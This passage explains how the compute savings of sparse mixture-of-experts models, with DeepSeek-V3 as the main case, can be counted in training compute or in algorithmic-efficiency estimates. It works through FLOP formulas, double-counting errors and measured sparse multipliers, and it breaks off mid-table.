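# Whether efficiency gains from sparse models count as algorithmic progress in estimates of effective compute

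## Sparse models, training compute and effective compute

Effective compute measures the size of an AI training run by both its training compute and the efficiency of its methods. Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) the run performs. Researchers use effective compute to separate progress in AI that comes from using more training compute from progress that comes from finding methods that need less of it to reach the same result. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

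Sparse models make this separation less clear. A dense model uses all its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, on every piece of text. A sparse model has many parameters but uses only some of them on each piece, so it can match a dense model while performing fewer operations. Estimates of algorithmic progress depend on whether the analyst credits this saving to a better method or treats the sparse training run as equivalent to a larger dense one.

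### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the standard design, each token becomes a list of numbers (a vector) that passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then transforms each token's vector separately. In a typical dense transformer, the feed-forward networks hold about three quarters of the layers' parameters, according to the arithmetic in *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, an online guide to training large models.

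A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer has many feed-forward networks in place of the single one. These are the experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, wrote the output of such a layer for an input x as

y = G₁(x)E₁(x) + G₂(x)E₂(x) + … + Gₙ(x)Eₙ(x),

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and Gᵢ(x) is the weight that the router gives to it. The router multiplies x by a matrix of its own to get one score for each expert. It keeps the k highest scores and sets the weights of all the other experts to zero. An expert with zero weight would add nothing to the sum, so the computer does not run it. Training adjusts the router and the experts together.

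Without correction, the router tends to keep picking the same few experts, because those it picks early on learn faster and then score even higher. Shazeer and colleagues added a penalty for uneven use to the training objective. DeepSeek (2024), the Chinese company behind the MoE model DeepSeek-V3, mainly corrects the imbalance by slightly lowering the scores of overloaded experts and raising those of underused ones after each training step.

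Sparse models are useful because extra parameters help even when each token uses only a few of them. Shazeer and colleagues tested this in recurrent networks, the design that came before the transformer. They raised the total number of experts from 4 to 4,096 while keeping four active and holding the arithmetic at about 8 million multiply-and-add steps per word. The largest model had 24% lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) than ordinary models with the same amount of arithmetic.

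Model size therefore has to be given as two numbers. Total parameters are all those the model stores, and active parameters are those it uses on one token. The two numbers are equal in a dense model but very different in DeepSeek-V3. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) shows this difference with parameter counts for a single MoE layer. Each MoE layer has 256 experts, from which the router picks eight for each token, plus one shared expert that processes every token.

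| Part of the layer | Parameters stored | Parameters used on one token |
|---|---|---|
| Attention block | 187 million | 187 million |
| Router | 2 million | 2 million |
| Experts | 11,318 million (257 experts) | 396 million (9 experts) |
| Whole layer | 11,507 million | 585 million |

The first three of the model's 61 layers are dense, and the feed-forward network in each has exactly as many parameters as nine experts. An MoE layer therefore requires about as much arithmetic per token as a dense layer, though it stores about twenty times as many parameters. Of the model's 671 billion total parameters, 37 billion are active on each token, which gives an activation ratio of about 5.5%.

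MoE is the most common form of conditional computation, which also includes "early exit" designs that let a token exit before the last layer. In *Mixture-of-Depths*, Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024) built transformers in which a router sends only a fixed number of tokens through certain layers and the rest skip them.

### Counting the operations in training

Almost all of a transformer's training compute goes to multiplying vectors by matrices of parameters. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a token that passes through N parameters requires about 2N operations.

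In the backward pass the training program works out how to change the parameters so as to reduce the error. For every matrix it needs two derivatives of the error. One is with respect to the parameters in the matrix, and gives the change to make to them. The other is with respect to the inputs of the matrix, and the program passes it back to the layer before. As How To Scale Your Model derives, each derivative takes a matrix multiplication as large as the one in the forward pass. The backward pass thus costs 2N + 2N = 4N operations per token, and the two passes together cost 6N. For a training run on D tokens,

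C ≈ 6ND.

A dense model with 10 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used this estimate to relate the compute of language models to their performance. The paper excluded embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into vectors, from N. It also left out the compute used to compare each token with the others in its context, which does not depend on N and is small when the context is short. How short the context must be depends on the model's width. For a typical transformer with vectors of about 8,000 numbers, these comparisons take as much compute as everything else at around 64,000 tokens, according to *How To Scale Your Model*.

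For a sparse model the derivation is the same, except that a token meets fewer parameters. An expert that the router passes over performs no operations in the forward pass. It had no effect on the prediction for that token either, so the program has nothing to calculate for it in the backward pass. N becomes the number of active parameters:

C ≈ 6 × N_active × D.

*Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) calculates N_active by adding the parameters in attention, any dense feed-forward layers, the shared experts and the experts chosen for the token. *Estimation*, the guide to the research group Epoch AI's database of notable AI models, likewise counts only the active experts.

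DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its main training run took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using total parameters in the formula would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about eighteen times as much, because it would count operations that were never performed.

C counts only arithmetic operations, so two training runs with equal C can need quite different hardware. DeepSeek still had to hold all 671 billion parameters in memory, and its chips had to send tokens to one another to reach the right experts. The same requirements apply when a model is run for users. Epoch AI estimates that serving an MoE model is generally cheaper than serving a dense model with the same total parameters, but more expensive than serving one with the same active parameters.

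### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

The practice of measuring AI progress by the fall in compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance comes largely from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). Researchers usually reported new methods as gains in accuracy, which are hard to compare. Hernandez and Brown point out that a rise from 94.99% to 99.99% is much more impressive than a rise from 89% to 94%. They instead took the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, as a fixed target and trained later designs until each matched it. They calculated the compute used by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images processed. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

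Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, carried the approach over to text, and they put the underlying idea simply: one method is twice as good as another if it gets the same result with half the compute. Effective compute turns that idea into a formula,

E = C × A,

where C is training compute and A is the efficiency gain over a stated reference method. Suppose a new method halves the compute needed. Then A = 2, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP with the new method has an effective compute of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The unit has changed along the way. E is a number of operations of the reference method, the number a developer would have needed without the improvement.

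Hernandez and Brown estimated the growth of effective compute in the largest experiments between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in training compute by the 25-fold efficiency gain on their AlexNet test. The result, 7.5 million, is their estimate of how much further developers would have had to scale up the methods of 2012 to get the models of 2018. They called this part of their work more speculative than the rest. It applies an efficiency gain measured in image classification to quite different kinds of systems.

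They counted operations rather than parameters or memory because, in their experience, arithmetic usually limited research. That reason is weaker for a sparse design that saves arithmetic but uses more memory. They also attributed part of the 44-fold gain to sparsity, a factor of at least 4.3 by a rough estimate. That sparsity differed from an MoE model's, so it is not a clear precedent for counting the MoE saving in A. The image classifiers had fewer connections between units, in a fixed pattern, and every image still passed through all the parameters. An MoE model leaves a large number of its parameters unused for any given input.

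The general name for A comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They wanted to compare improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a web browser, and they needed a common unit. They chose the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), and calculate it in four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C and without the improvement, making the best use of that compute, and measure its performance.
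2. Measure the performance of a model with the same compute C and with the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to reach this higher performance.
4. Divide: the CEG is C′/C.

An improvement has a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 5 if a model without it needs five times the training compute to perform as well. The CEG of a sparse model over a dense reference model is its sparse multiplier. Davidson and colleagues note that the CEG depends on which family of models is used in the comparison, because families differ in how fast they improve with compute.

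A can also change with the scale of training, so Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat the CEG as a function of compute. They found that the transformer's advantage over recurrent networks was about 8-fold at an easy performance target and 29-fold at a harder one. They also found that gains do not always multiply. The separate gains from one set of improvements had a product of 21.7, but the combined gain was only 7.9. A value of A is safe to use only near the scale at which it was measured and against the same reference method.

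The factor A usually includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms, since both lower the compute needed for a given result. In a newsletter essay, Epoch AI therefore calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer and prefers "software progress".

Sparse models are hard to fit into the formula because their saving could be counted in either factor. There is good evidence that they can save compute. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) cites large-scale work in which MoE models match or exceed dense ones at comparable or lower active compute. In DeepSeek's own tests, the base version of V3 beat Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks, although the Llama model has eleven times as many active parameters. The two companies used different data and training methods, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage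 came from sparsity.

Suppose a controlled experiment showed that a sparse model reached a dense model's performance with a quarter of the operations. Measured against the dense method, the sparse model's effective compute is four times the operations it performed. An analyst can set C to the operations performed and A to 4, or set C to the number of operations the dense model would have needed and leave A at 1. Both choices give the same effective compute, C times A, but only the first counts the saving as algorithmic progress.

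## Ways to record a sparse model's saving

An analyst can measure the size of a sparse training run in at least four ways, using the operations it performed, the operations a dense model would have needed, the model's total parameters, or the hours its chips ran. For DeepSeek-V3, the results range from 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek released the model in December 2024, and engineers still use it as a test case. *DeepSeek-V3*, a series of posts analysing its training speed, calls it "an unusually clean exemplar" of a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. MLPerf 6.0, an industry benchmark for AI hardware, includes it as a large-scale training task.

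### Four counts of one training run

The active-operation count calculates training compute as 6 × N_active × D, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3. The sparse saving then appears in the efficiency factor A instead of the compute figure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends this count, and Epoch AI also uses it.

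The formula leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the model's developers, puts the total at about 250 billion operations per token for texts of 4,096 tokens, compared with 222 billion from the formula. Over the whole training run, the higher figure gives 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 13% more than the formula does.

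The dense-equivalent count is the number of operations performed times the sparse multiplier, m. Controlled experiments have produced values of m below and above 3, and as high as 6. DeepSeek-V3's training run counts as 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP if m is 3 and 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP if m is 6. Both figures count the operations of a hypothetical dense model rather than those the chips performed.

A dense-equivalent count therefore depends on the choice of dense model. Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train by the 6ND formula, according to Erben and colleagues. An analyst who judged the two models equally good could use that figure as DeepSeek-V3's dense equivalent, which would make m nearly 12. But this m would also include the effects of differences in the two companies' data and training methods. A usable m has to come from a comparison that varies only sparsity, at a scale close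 to DeepSeek-V3's training run.

The total-parameter count uses all 671 billion parameters in the formula and gives 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It is easy to use by accident because people usually quote a model's size as its total parameters. As a dense-equivalent count, it would be right only if m were about 18, meaning that a parameter unused for most tokens contributed as much as one used for every token. It is at best an upper bound on the dense equivalent, because a dense model with the same total parameters and the same data should perform at least as well.

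The chip-hour count starts from the hardware. Erben and colleagues give the general formula: multiply the number of chips, their peak speed, the training time and the utilisation, which is the share of the peak speed that the run achieved. DeepSeek reports 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chip, of which 2.664 million went to the main training run and the rest to handling longer texts and to post-training. Zhao and colleagues measured 385 trillion operations per second on each chip. They give this as 38.94% of the peak in BF16, a 16-bit number format, so the peak is about 989 trillion. If that speed held for all the hours,

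2.788 million × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10¹² × 0.3894 ≈ 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The main run alone comes to 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which equals 250 billion operations per token times 14.8 trillion tokens. This agreement is not an independent check, because engineers calculate utilisation from tokens processed per second times operations per token, so the published 38.94% already depends on a count of operations.

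An analyst without a published utilisation figure has to guess one. Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation in language-model training between 20% and 60%, which for DeepSeek's chip-hours gives a range of 2.0 × 10²⁴ to 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The estimate also depends on matching the utilisation figure to the right numerical precision. DeepSeek ran most of the matrix multiplications in FP8, an 8-bit format for which chips typically have twice the peak speed. The calculation above still holds because the 38.94% refers to the BF16 peak, but applying that percentage to an FP8 peak twice as high would give 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A commenter on *artemium's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, assumed an FP8 peak of 1,400 trillion operations per second and 40% utilisation, and got about 6 × 10²⁴.

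| Count | Calculation for DeepSeek-V3 | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Active operations | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Chip-hours | 2.788 million hours at 385 trillion operations per second | 3.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Dense equivalent, m = 3 | 3 × active operations | 9.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Dense equivalent, m = 6 | 6 × active operations | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Total parameters | 6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion | 6.0 × 10²⁵ |

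The chip-hour result is close to the active-operation count because both estimate operations performed, and both leave the sparse saving in A.

### Moving the saving between C and A

An analyst who moves a factor m from A to C replaces C with mC and A with A/m, and effective compute does not change:

(mC) × (A/m) = C × A.

If m = 6 for DeepSeek-V3 and sparsity is its only improvement over the reference method, there are several ways to record the run, two of which are wrong.

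| Treatment of the saving | C (FLOP) | A | E (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In A | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 6 | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |
| In C | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 1 | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Total parameters in C, with A corrected | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | 0.33 | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |
| In both (error) | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 6 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| In neither (error) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

Even calculating C from the total parameter count gives the right product of A and C, provided A is adjusted to compensate. A must then be below 1, because C is larger than the number of dense operations that the run's performance justifies.

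Counting the sparse model's saving, m, twice makes effective compute m times too large, and omitting it makes effective compute m times too small. With m = 6, the two results differ by a factor of 36. Either mistake can happen when the compute figures (C) and the efficiency trend (A) come from different sources. An analyst might count m twice by taking compute figures already converted to dense equivalents and multiplying them by an efficiency trend from experiments that compare sparse models with dense ones. Another might omit m by combining active-operation counts with an efficiency trend measured only on dense models. Both sources could be sound, so the mistake is hard to spot unless each one states its unit.

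If a run has other improvements besides sparsity, the analyst has to divide the combined gain by the sparse part, m, to find the remainder. For example, if the full set of methods gives A = 12 and m = 6, moving the sparse part into C leaves 12/6 = 2 for everything else. Taking the remainder from a separate experiment on the other improvements would be risky because gains do not always multiply, as Gundlach and colleagues found. If those improvements gave a factor of 3 when tested alone, the analyst would get a total of 6 × 3 = 18 instead of 12.

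For a single run, the choice between counting active operations and counting dense equivalents only changes how the saving is divided between C and A. The choice matters when a forecaster projects C and A separately. Suppose that over three years the active operations in the largest runs grow 64-fold, other methods improve 8-fold, and developers switch from dense to sparse models with m = 6. Counting active operations gives 64-fold growth in C and 48-fold growth in A, while counting dense equivalents gives 384-fold growth in C and 8-fold growth in A. Effective compute grows 3,072-fold under both counts.

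Now suppose that both expect the supply of chips to stop growing, so they hold C constant and assume that A will repeat its past growth over the next three years. The active-operation forecast is a 48-fold rise in effective compute, and the dense-equivalent forecast is an 8-fold rise. They differ because only the larger forecast includes a second sixfold gain from sparsity. Developers may find further savings by making models sparser still, but a forecaster has to assess directly whether the technology allows this, however the past gain was recorded.

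The choice also matters when a rule refers to C alone, because A can't then offset the difference. DeepSeek-V3 is below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP if only active operations are counted, but above it if the dense-equivalent count is used with m = 6.

### Gains in chip utilisation

Other gains besides sparsity can also end up in both factors. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) argues that some of what developers call algorithmic progress belongs under compute. He is responding to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about 4-fold a year. Amodei included better ways of running a model on the hardware in his description of these gains. Over seven years that rate would compound to about 16,000-fold, which Byrnes finds impossible to believe for algorithms alone, so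 he suspects double counting.

In one of his examples, a company runs its chips at 60% of their peak speed. It buys more chips, but the larger network causes delays and utilisation drops to 40%. Its engineers then rewrite the software and bring utilisation back to 60%. This makes the chips 1.5 times as productive, and it would be natural to record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain.

But suppose the company had doubled its number of chips and utilisation had stayed at 60%. It would then perform twice as many operations, so C would have doubled. That figure already includes the engineers' work, because without it utilisation would have fallen to 40% and C would have grown only 1.33-fold. Multiplying by 1.5 for their work would count it twice and wrongly give a 3-fold increase.

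Byrnes treats low-precision arithmetic in the same way. A company buys chips that support smaller number formats and adapts its training method to them, which cuts costs by a factor of 1.3. An outside observer would already count this as a hardware improvement, because the new chips perform more operations per dollar.

Byrnes admits that he has no experience of training language models, and he is guessing at what Amodei included. One reader objected that Amodei's figure was for the current rate, not for all seven years. The accounting argument holds whatever Amodei meant, and some evidence suggests that utilisation gains mostly offset the losses from using larger clusters. Another commenter on Byrnes's essay collected figures from large training runs and found utilisation of 30% for a single chip in 2019, 46% for about 6,000 chips in 2022 and 39% for 32,000 chips in 2025. Developers did a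 great deal of engineering in those years, and most of it went into making runs larger at roughly constant utilisation.

The gains can still be large when the original software is inefficient. NVIDIA reported in 2026 that six months of software changes had made training DeepSeek-V3 nearly ten times faster in one programming framework, on the same 256 chips. The model and the operations needed to train it stayed the same. If a company used the extra speed to perform more operations, the whole gain would be counted as an increase in C.

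Byrnes's argument suggests that a gain belongs under compute if the chosen measure of compute already registers it. Better utilisation belongs there because it raises the number of operations a chip performs in an hour. Sparsity instead lowers the number of operations needed for a given performance. If C counts active operations, it doesn't register that saving, so the saving has to go into A. Byrnes does this in his own breakdown, where he lists MoE as a 2-fold or perhaps 3-fold improvement in the learning algorithm, separately from gains in utilisation and precision. If C is a dense-equivalent count, it already includes the saving, and adding it to A would count it twice, which is the mistake Byrnes describes.

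Part of the engineering behind MoE models does belong under compute. NVIDIA's technical report *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes how memory, communication and arithmetic compete in MoE models, so that easing one demand often adds to another. A sparse model may therefore need fewer operations but run them more slowly. If m = 6, but the sparse model runs at 30% utilisation where a dense one would run at 45%, the saving in chip-hours is only 6 × 30/45 = 4. If engineers raise the sparse model's utilisation to 45%, the saving rises to 6. That extra factor of 1.5 comes from utilisation, and an operation count already includes it.

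DeepSeek's utilisation of about 39% looks similar to that of large dense runs, but the comparison favours DeepSeek because Zhao and colleagues measured utilisation against the BF16 peak, while many of the operations ran in the faster FP8 format. They also report that up to 20 of the processing units on each H800 were unavailable for arithmetic because they had to handle communication.

Some design choices affect both C and m. DeepSeek spread the 256 experts of each layer over eight servers, 32 on each. A token's eight chosen experts could be on eight different servers, and the slow network between servers would then have to carry the token eight times. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers, so the network carries it at most four times. The extra speed raises utilisation and so belongs in C. But a token then cannot always reach the experts with the highest scores.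 If that makes the model worse, it lowers m.

### Numerical precision and 2:4 sparsity

Low precision is a clearer case than sparsity because it leaves the number of operations unchanged and makes each one faster. Erben and colleagues note that halving the number of bits typically doubles the operations a chip can perform per second. They also report that models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well in 32-bit and 16-bit formats. DeepSeek found a similar result for FP8. In its tests on two earlier models, with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, the loss of accuracy compared with BF16 stayed below 0.25%. An FP8 operation therefore contributes nearly as much to training as a BF16 operation, so it makes sense to count each as one operation. The gain from FP8 then appears as more operations per chip-hour, and any small loss in quality lowers A.

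This breaks down for more extreme formats. BitNet reduces most parameters to a single bit and replaces multiplications with much simpler operations. Erben and colleagues suggest that for large BitNet models the coefficient in 6ND might fall to as little as 0.16, which they get by dividing 6 by a roughly 38-fold energy saving. They say they aim to count the operations actually performed, but their calculation weights operations by energy use, so it measures energy rather than operations. The same method would also lower the count for an FP8 run, but they do not apply it there. Discounting low-energy operations in C would shift the benefit of low precision into A.

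Chip specifications use another convention for 2:4 sparsity, in which two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to the result, so recent Nvidia chips can skip those multiplications and finish in about half the time. Nvidia therefore advertises a second peak speed for 2:4 matrices, double the ordinary one, which counts the skipped multiplications as if the chip had done them.

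A chip-hour estimate depends on which peak speed it uses. A chip with an ordinary BF16 peak of 989 trillion operations per second would have an advertised 2:4 peak of about 1,980 trillion. Using the higher number for DeepSeek-V3 with the same utilisation would double the estimate to 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, even though an MoE model's experts are ordinary dense matrices and get no benefit from 2:4 hardware. For a run that did use the 2:4 pattern, Erben and colleagues recommend counting only operations on non-zero parameters and using the corresponding peak speed in a chip-hour estimate. This has to be the ordinary peak to agree with their count, because the advertised 2:4 figure includes the zeros.

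The doubled specification, like dense-equivalent counting, gives credit for work that the hardware avoided, but it is a poor precedent because it ignores how well the model performs. It compares the chip's work with the work required for the same matrix, zeros included, regardless of whether a network with half its parameters set to zero is as good as a full one. The corresponding calculation for an MoE layer would include every expert to which the router gave a weight of zero, as if the chip had run the expert and then multiplied its output by zero. For DeepSeek-V3, that is the total-parameter count of 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the dense-equivalent count even with m = 6.

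## Measuring the saving against a dense model

A dense-equivalent count needs a value for m, the sparse multiplier, which researchers estimate by training sparse and dense models under matched conditions. Their estimates range from about 2 to more than 10. Some of this range reflects real differences between sparse designs, since a model that uses one expert in 32 saves more compute than a model that uses one in eight. The rest comes from how the researchers trained the dense model, how many tokens they used and what they counted as equal performance.

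### From two loss curves to a multiplier

Suppose a sparse model and a dense model each get 10²⁰ FLOP of training, and the sparse one ends with the lower loss (the average error in predicting the next token). This shows which design is better, but not how much compute the difference is worth. To find that, researchers also need to know how quickly a dense model's loss falls as its budget grows. The full procedure has five steps:

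1. Choose several training budgets. At each one, train dense models of several sizes, giving the larger models fewer tokens so that 6ND always equals the budget.
2. Record the lowest loss at each budget. A model that is too small lacks capacity and a model that is too large sees too few tokens, so the best size lies in between.
3. Do the same for the sparse design, with active parameters in the formula.
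4. For each design, fit a curve of lowest loss against compute.
5. Take a sparse result and read off the dense budget that gives the same loss.

An experiment that fixes compute and varies model size and data in this way is an isoFLOP comparison. The multiplier is

m = C_dense / C_sparse,

where the two budgets give the same loss.

The shapes of the two curves determine whether m stays the same at larger budgets. Suppose the lowest dense loss follows aC^(−p) and the lowest sparse loss follows bC^(−q). Setting the two equal gives

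m = (a/b)^(1/p) × C_sparse^(q/p − 1).

If p and q are equal, the last factor is 1 and m is constant. If the sparse curve is steeper (q > p), m grows with the budget. A difference between p and q that is hard to see in small experiments may still have a large effect on m at a budget ten thousand times larger.

Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues (2021) used a simpler version of this calculation in *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts*, and their results provide a small example. One of their sparse models took 1.30 × 10²¹ FLOP to train and scored 68.2% on average across six tasks. A dense model trained with 3.57 × 10²¹ FLOP scored 66.8%, and a larger one trained with 7.08 × 10²¹ FLOP scored 69.6%. The sparse score is halfway between the dense scores, so a dense model would need about 5.03 × 10²¹ FLOP to match it, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. The multiplier is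 therefore 5.03/1.30 ≈ 3.9.

The measured m will be too high if the dense model is badly trained, and too low if the sparse model is. The two designs also need different settings. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, found that at large compute budgets MoE models do best with a much larger batch (the tokens a model processes between parameter updates) than dense models do. They attribute this to each expert learning from only some of the tokens in a batch. The best settings also vary with sparsity. In tests with about 10 million active parameters, *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) found that the best batch size and learning rate were both higher with one expert in 32 active than with one in 16. Researchers who reuse one design's settings for another therefore put the second at a disadvantage.

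The same procedure works with any reference method. *SMELT* (2026) compared ordinary MoE models with MoE models that run their middle layers twice, and fitted a separate curve to each. At 10²¹ FLOP, the models with repeated layers needed 14.7% less compute to reach the same loss, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.17. Since the reference was already sparse, this gain doesn't include the saving over a dense model.

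### An early comparison with a fixed number of tokens

Artetxe and colleagues at Meta trained dense models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters and four MoE models with 15 billion to 1.1 trillion. The MoE models had 512 experts in every second layer and used two of them for each token. Each had the same depth and width as one of the dense models and used roughly as much compute. All the models trained on 300 billion tokens.

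The sparse models did better at every size, but their advantage shrank as training compute increased. They needed about a quarter of the compute to match dense models trained with 2 to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and about half to match those trained with about 3 × 10²² FLOP. The average scores on the six tasks follow a similar pattern. Applying the calculation above to the three smaller MoE models gives multipliers of 3.6, 3.9 and 2.3. The largest MoE model scored higher than any dense model, so its multiplier is known only to be at least about 1.5.

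These results come from a single sparse design. Artetxe and colleagues took their training settings from GPT-3, a dense model, and did not vary the number of experts. They warn that this configuration may be poor for MoE models, so their multipliers are more likely to be too low than too high for a well-designed sparse model.

### Loss at different levels of sparsity

Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, ran isoFLOP comparisons at five compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP. They define sparsity as the share of experts that a token does not use, and they tested 0% (dense), 25%, 50%, 75%, 90%, 95% and 98%. For each combination of sparsity and budget, except 98% sparsity at the largest budget, they trained models of different sizes and fitted a curve to find the best size.

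At every compute budget, the sparser the model, the lower its best loss. The best sparse models had more total parameters than the best dense models but fewer active ones. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the best dense model had about 660 million parameters, while the best model at 95% sparsity had 5 billion in total and 340 million active. Because it had fewer active parameters, the sparse model could train on nearly twice as many tokens with the same compute.

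Abnar and colleagues do not report multipliers, but they did fit a formula for the loss from which one can calculate them:

L = 16,612/N^0.596 + 5,456/D^0.395 + 0.460(1 − S)^0.167 + 17.3/[(1 − S)^0.160 N^0.160] + 0.94.

Here N is the total number of parameters, D the number of tokens and S the sparsity. The first two terms fall as the model and its training data grow. The third falls as sparsity increases, but the fourth rises, which limits the benefit of adding parameters that are inactive for most tokens. The table applies the formula at 10²⁰ FLOP, using the best model sizes from the isoFLOP curves and interpolating between the tested sparsity levels.

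| Experts used per token | Active parameters | Total parameters | Loss at 10²⁰ FLOP | Dense budget for the same loss | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (dense) | 0.67 billion | 0.67 billion | 2.59 | 1 × 10²⁰ | 1 |
| 1 in 8 | 0.47 billion | 2.8 billion | 2.42 | 3 × 10²⁰ | 3 |
| 1 in 32 | 0.30 billion | 7.0 billion | 2.34 | 6 × 10²⁰ | 6 |

The multiplier is thus about 3 when a token uses one expert in eight and about 6 when it uses one in 32. Both figures are approximate because the formula's typical error is about 0.02 in loss, which in this range is equivalent to 15% to 20% of the compute.

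More recent work supports the trend. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, trained MoE models at Amazon with up to 2.7 billion active and 79 billion total parameters. In their fitted law, loss falls steadily with sparsity at a fixed number of operations, up to the sparsest models they covered, which leave 98.5% of their parameters unused on each token. When they instead fixed the hardware and training time, a less sparse model did best, because very sparse models run less efficiently on real chips. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) found lower loss with eight experts than with one at the same compute.

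Developers have applied the finding at a much larger scale. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32.6 billion are active, and each token uses eight of 384 experts. According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), Moonshot reported gains from increasing sparsity while keeping the number of active parameters fixed. Because this result compares sparse models with sparser ones, it shows that the saving continues to grow but does not give a multiplier over a dense model.

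### Efficiency leverage

Tian and colleagues at Ant Group measured the multiplier directly. They call it "efficiency leverage" and define it as C_dense/C_moe at equal loss. They first ran separate experiments to find the best learning rate, batch size and split of compute between model size and data for each design, then trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters.

To measure the effect of sparsity, the experiments kept the number of active experts fixed and varied the total, so the arithmetic per token stayed the same. The activation ratio, the share of experts that each token uses, ran from 100% down to 0.8%. At every compute budget from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the sparsest model had the lowest loss.

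They also varied granularity, which they define as twice the length of a token's vector divided by the width of an expert's hidden layer, so a higher value means smaller experts. Loss fell and then rose as they made the experts smaller and more numerous, and the best granularity was around 12. Other choices mattered less. For example, one shared expert was slightly better than none.

They combined these results in a law for the multiplier. With their fitted values it is

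m = (A + 0.0163)^(−k),

k = 0.0761 log₁₀ C + 0.117 log₂ G − 0.0167 (log₂ G)² − 1.23,

where A is the activation ratio, G the granularity and C the training compute. (The paper does not state the bases of the logarithms, but these reproduce its prediction.) For A = 3.1%, G = 12 and C = 10²² FLOP, k is 0.649 and m is 0.0473^(−0.649) ≈ 7.2. This is the source of the claim that sparse models can be more than seven times as efficient.

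Because of the constant 0.0163, each further halving of the activation ratio raises m by a smaller percentage. At the same compute and granularity, halving the ratio from 12.4% to 6.2% raises m by 46%, while halving it from 3.1% to 1.55% raises m by 29%.

The prediction for 10²² FLOP is at a budget more than thirty times larger than any used to fit the law, so Tian and colleagues tested it by training two bigger models on the same trillion tokens. They compared Ling-mini-beta, an MoE model with 17.5 billion total parameters, 0.85 billion active parameters and an activation ratio of 3.4%, with a dense model of 6.1 billion parameters. By the 6ND formula, training took about 5.1 × 10²¹ FLOP for the sparse model and 3.7 × 10²² for the dense one, a ratio of just over 7. Their final losses differed by only about 0.01.

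This is good evidence that a saving of about sevenfold is possible. But it comes from one pair of models, and both were trained on far more tokens than would make the best use of their compute. A developer with 3.7 × 10²² FLOP and no limit on model size could probably have reached a lower loss by training a larger dense model on fewer tokens. Ling-mini-beta could have been improved in the same way, so correcting for this in both models could raise or lower m.

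### Why the estimates differ

At the same compute budget and sparsity, Abnar and colleagues' experiments disagree with those of Tian and colleagues. The multipliers of 6, from Abnar and colleagues' formula, and 7, from Tian and colleagues, are close, but they are for budgets that differ by a factor of 100. The table gives the multiplier at 10²⁰ FLOP according to each fitted law.

| Experts used per token | Abnar and colleagues | Tian and colleagues, granularity 2 | Tian and colleagues, granularity 12 |
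|---|---|---|---|
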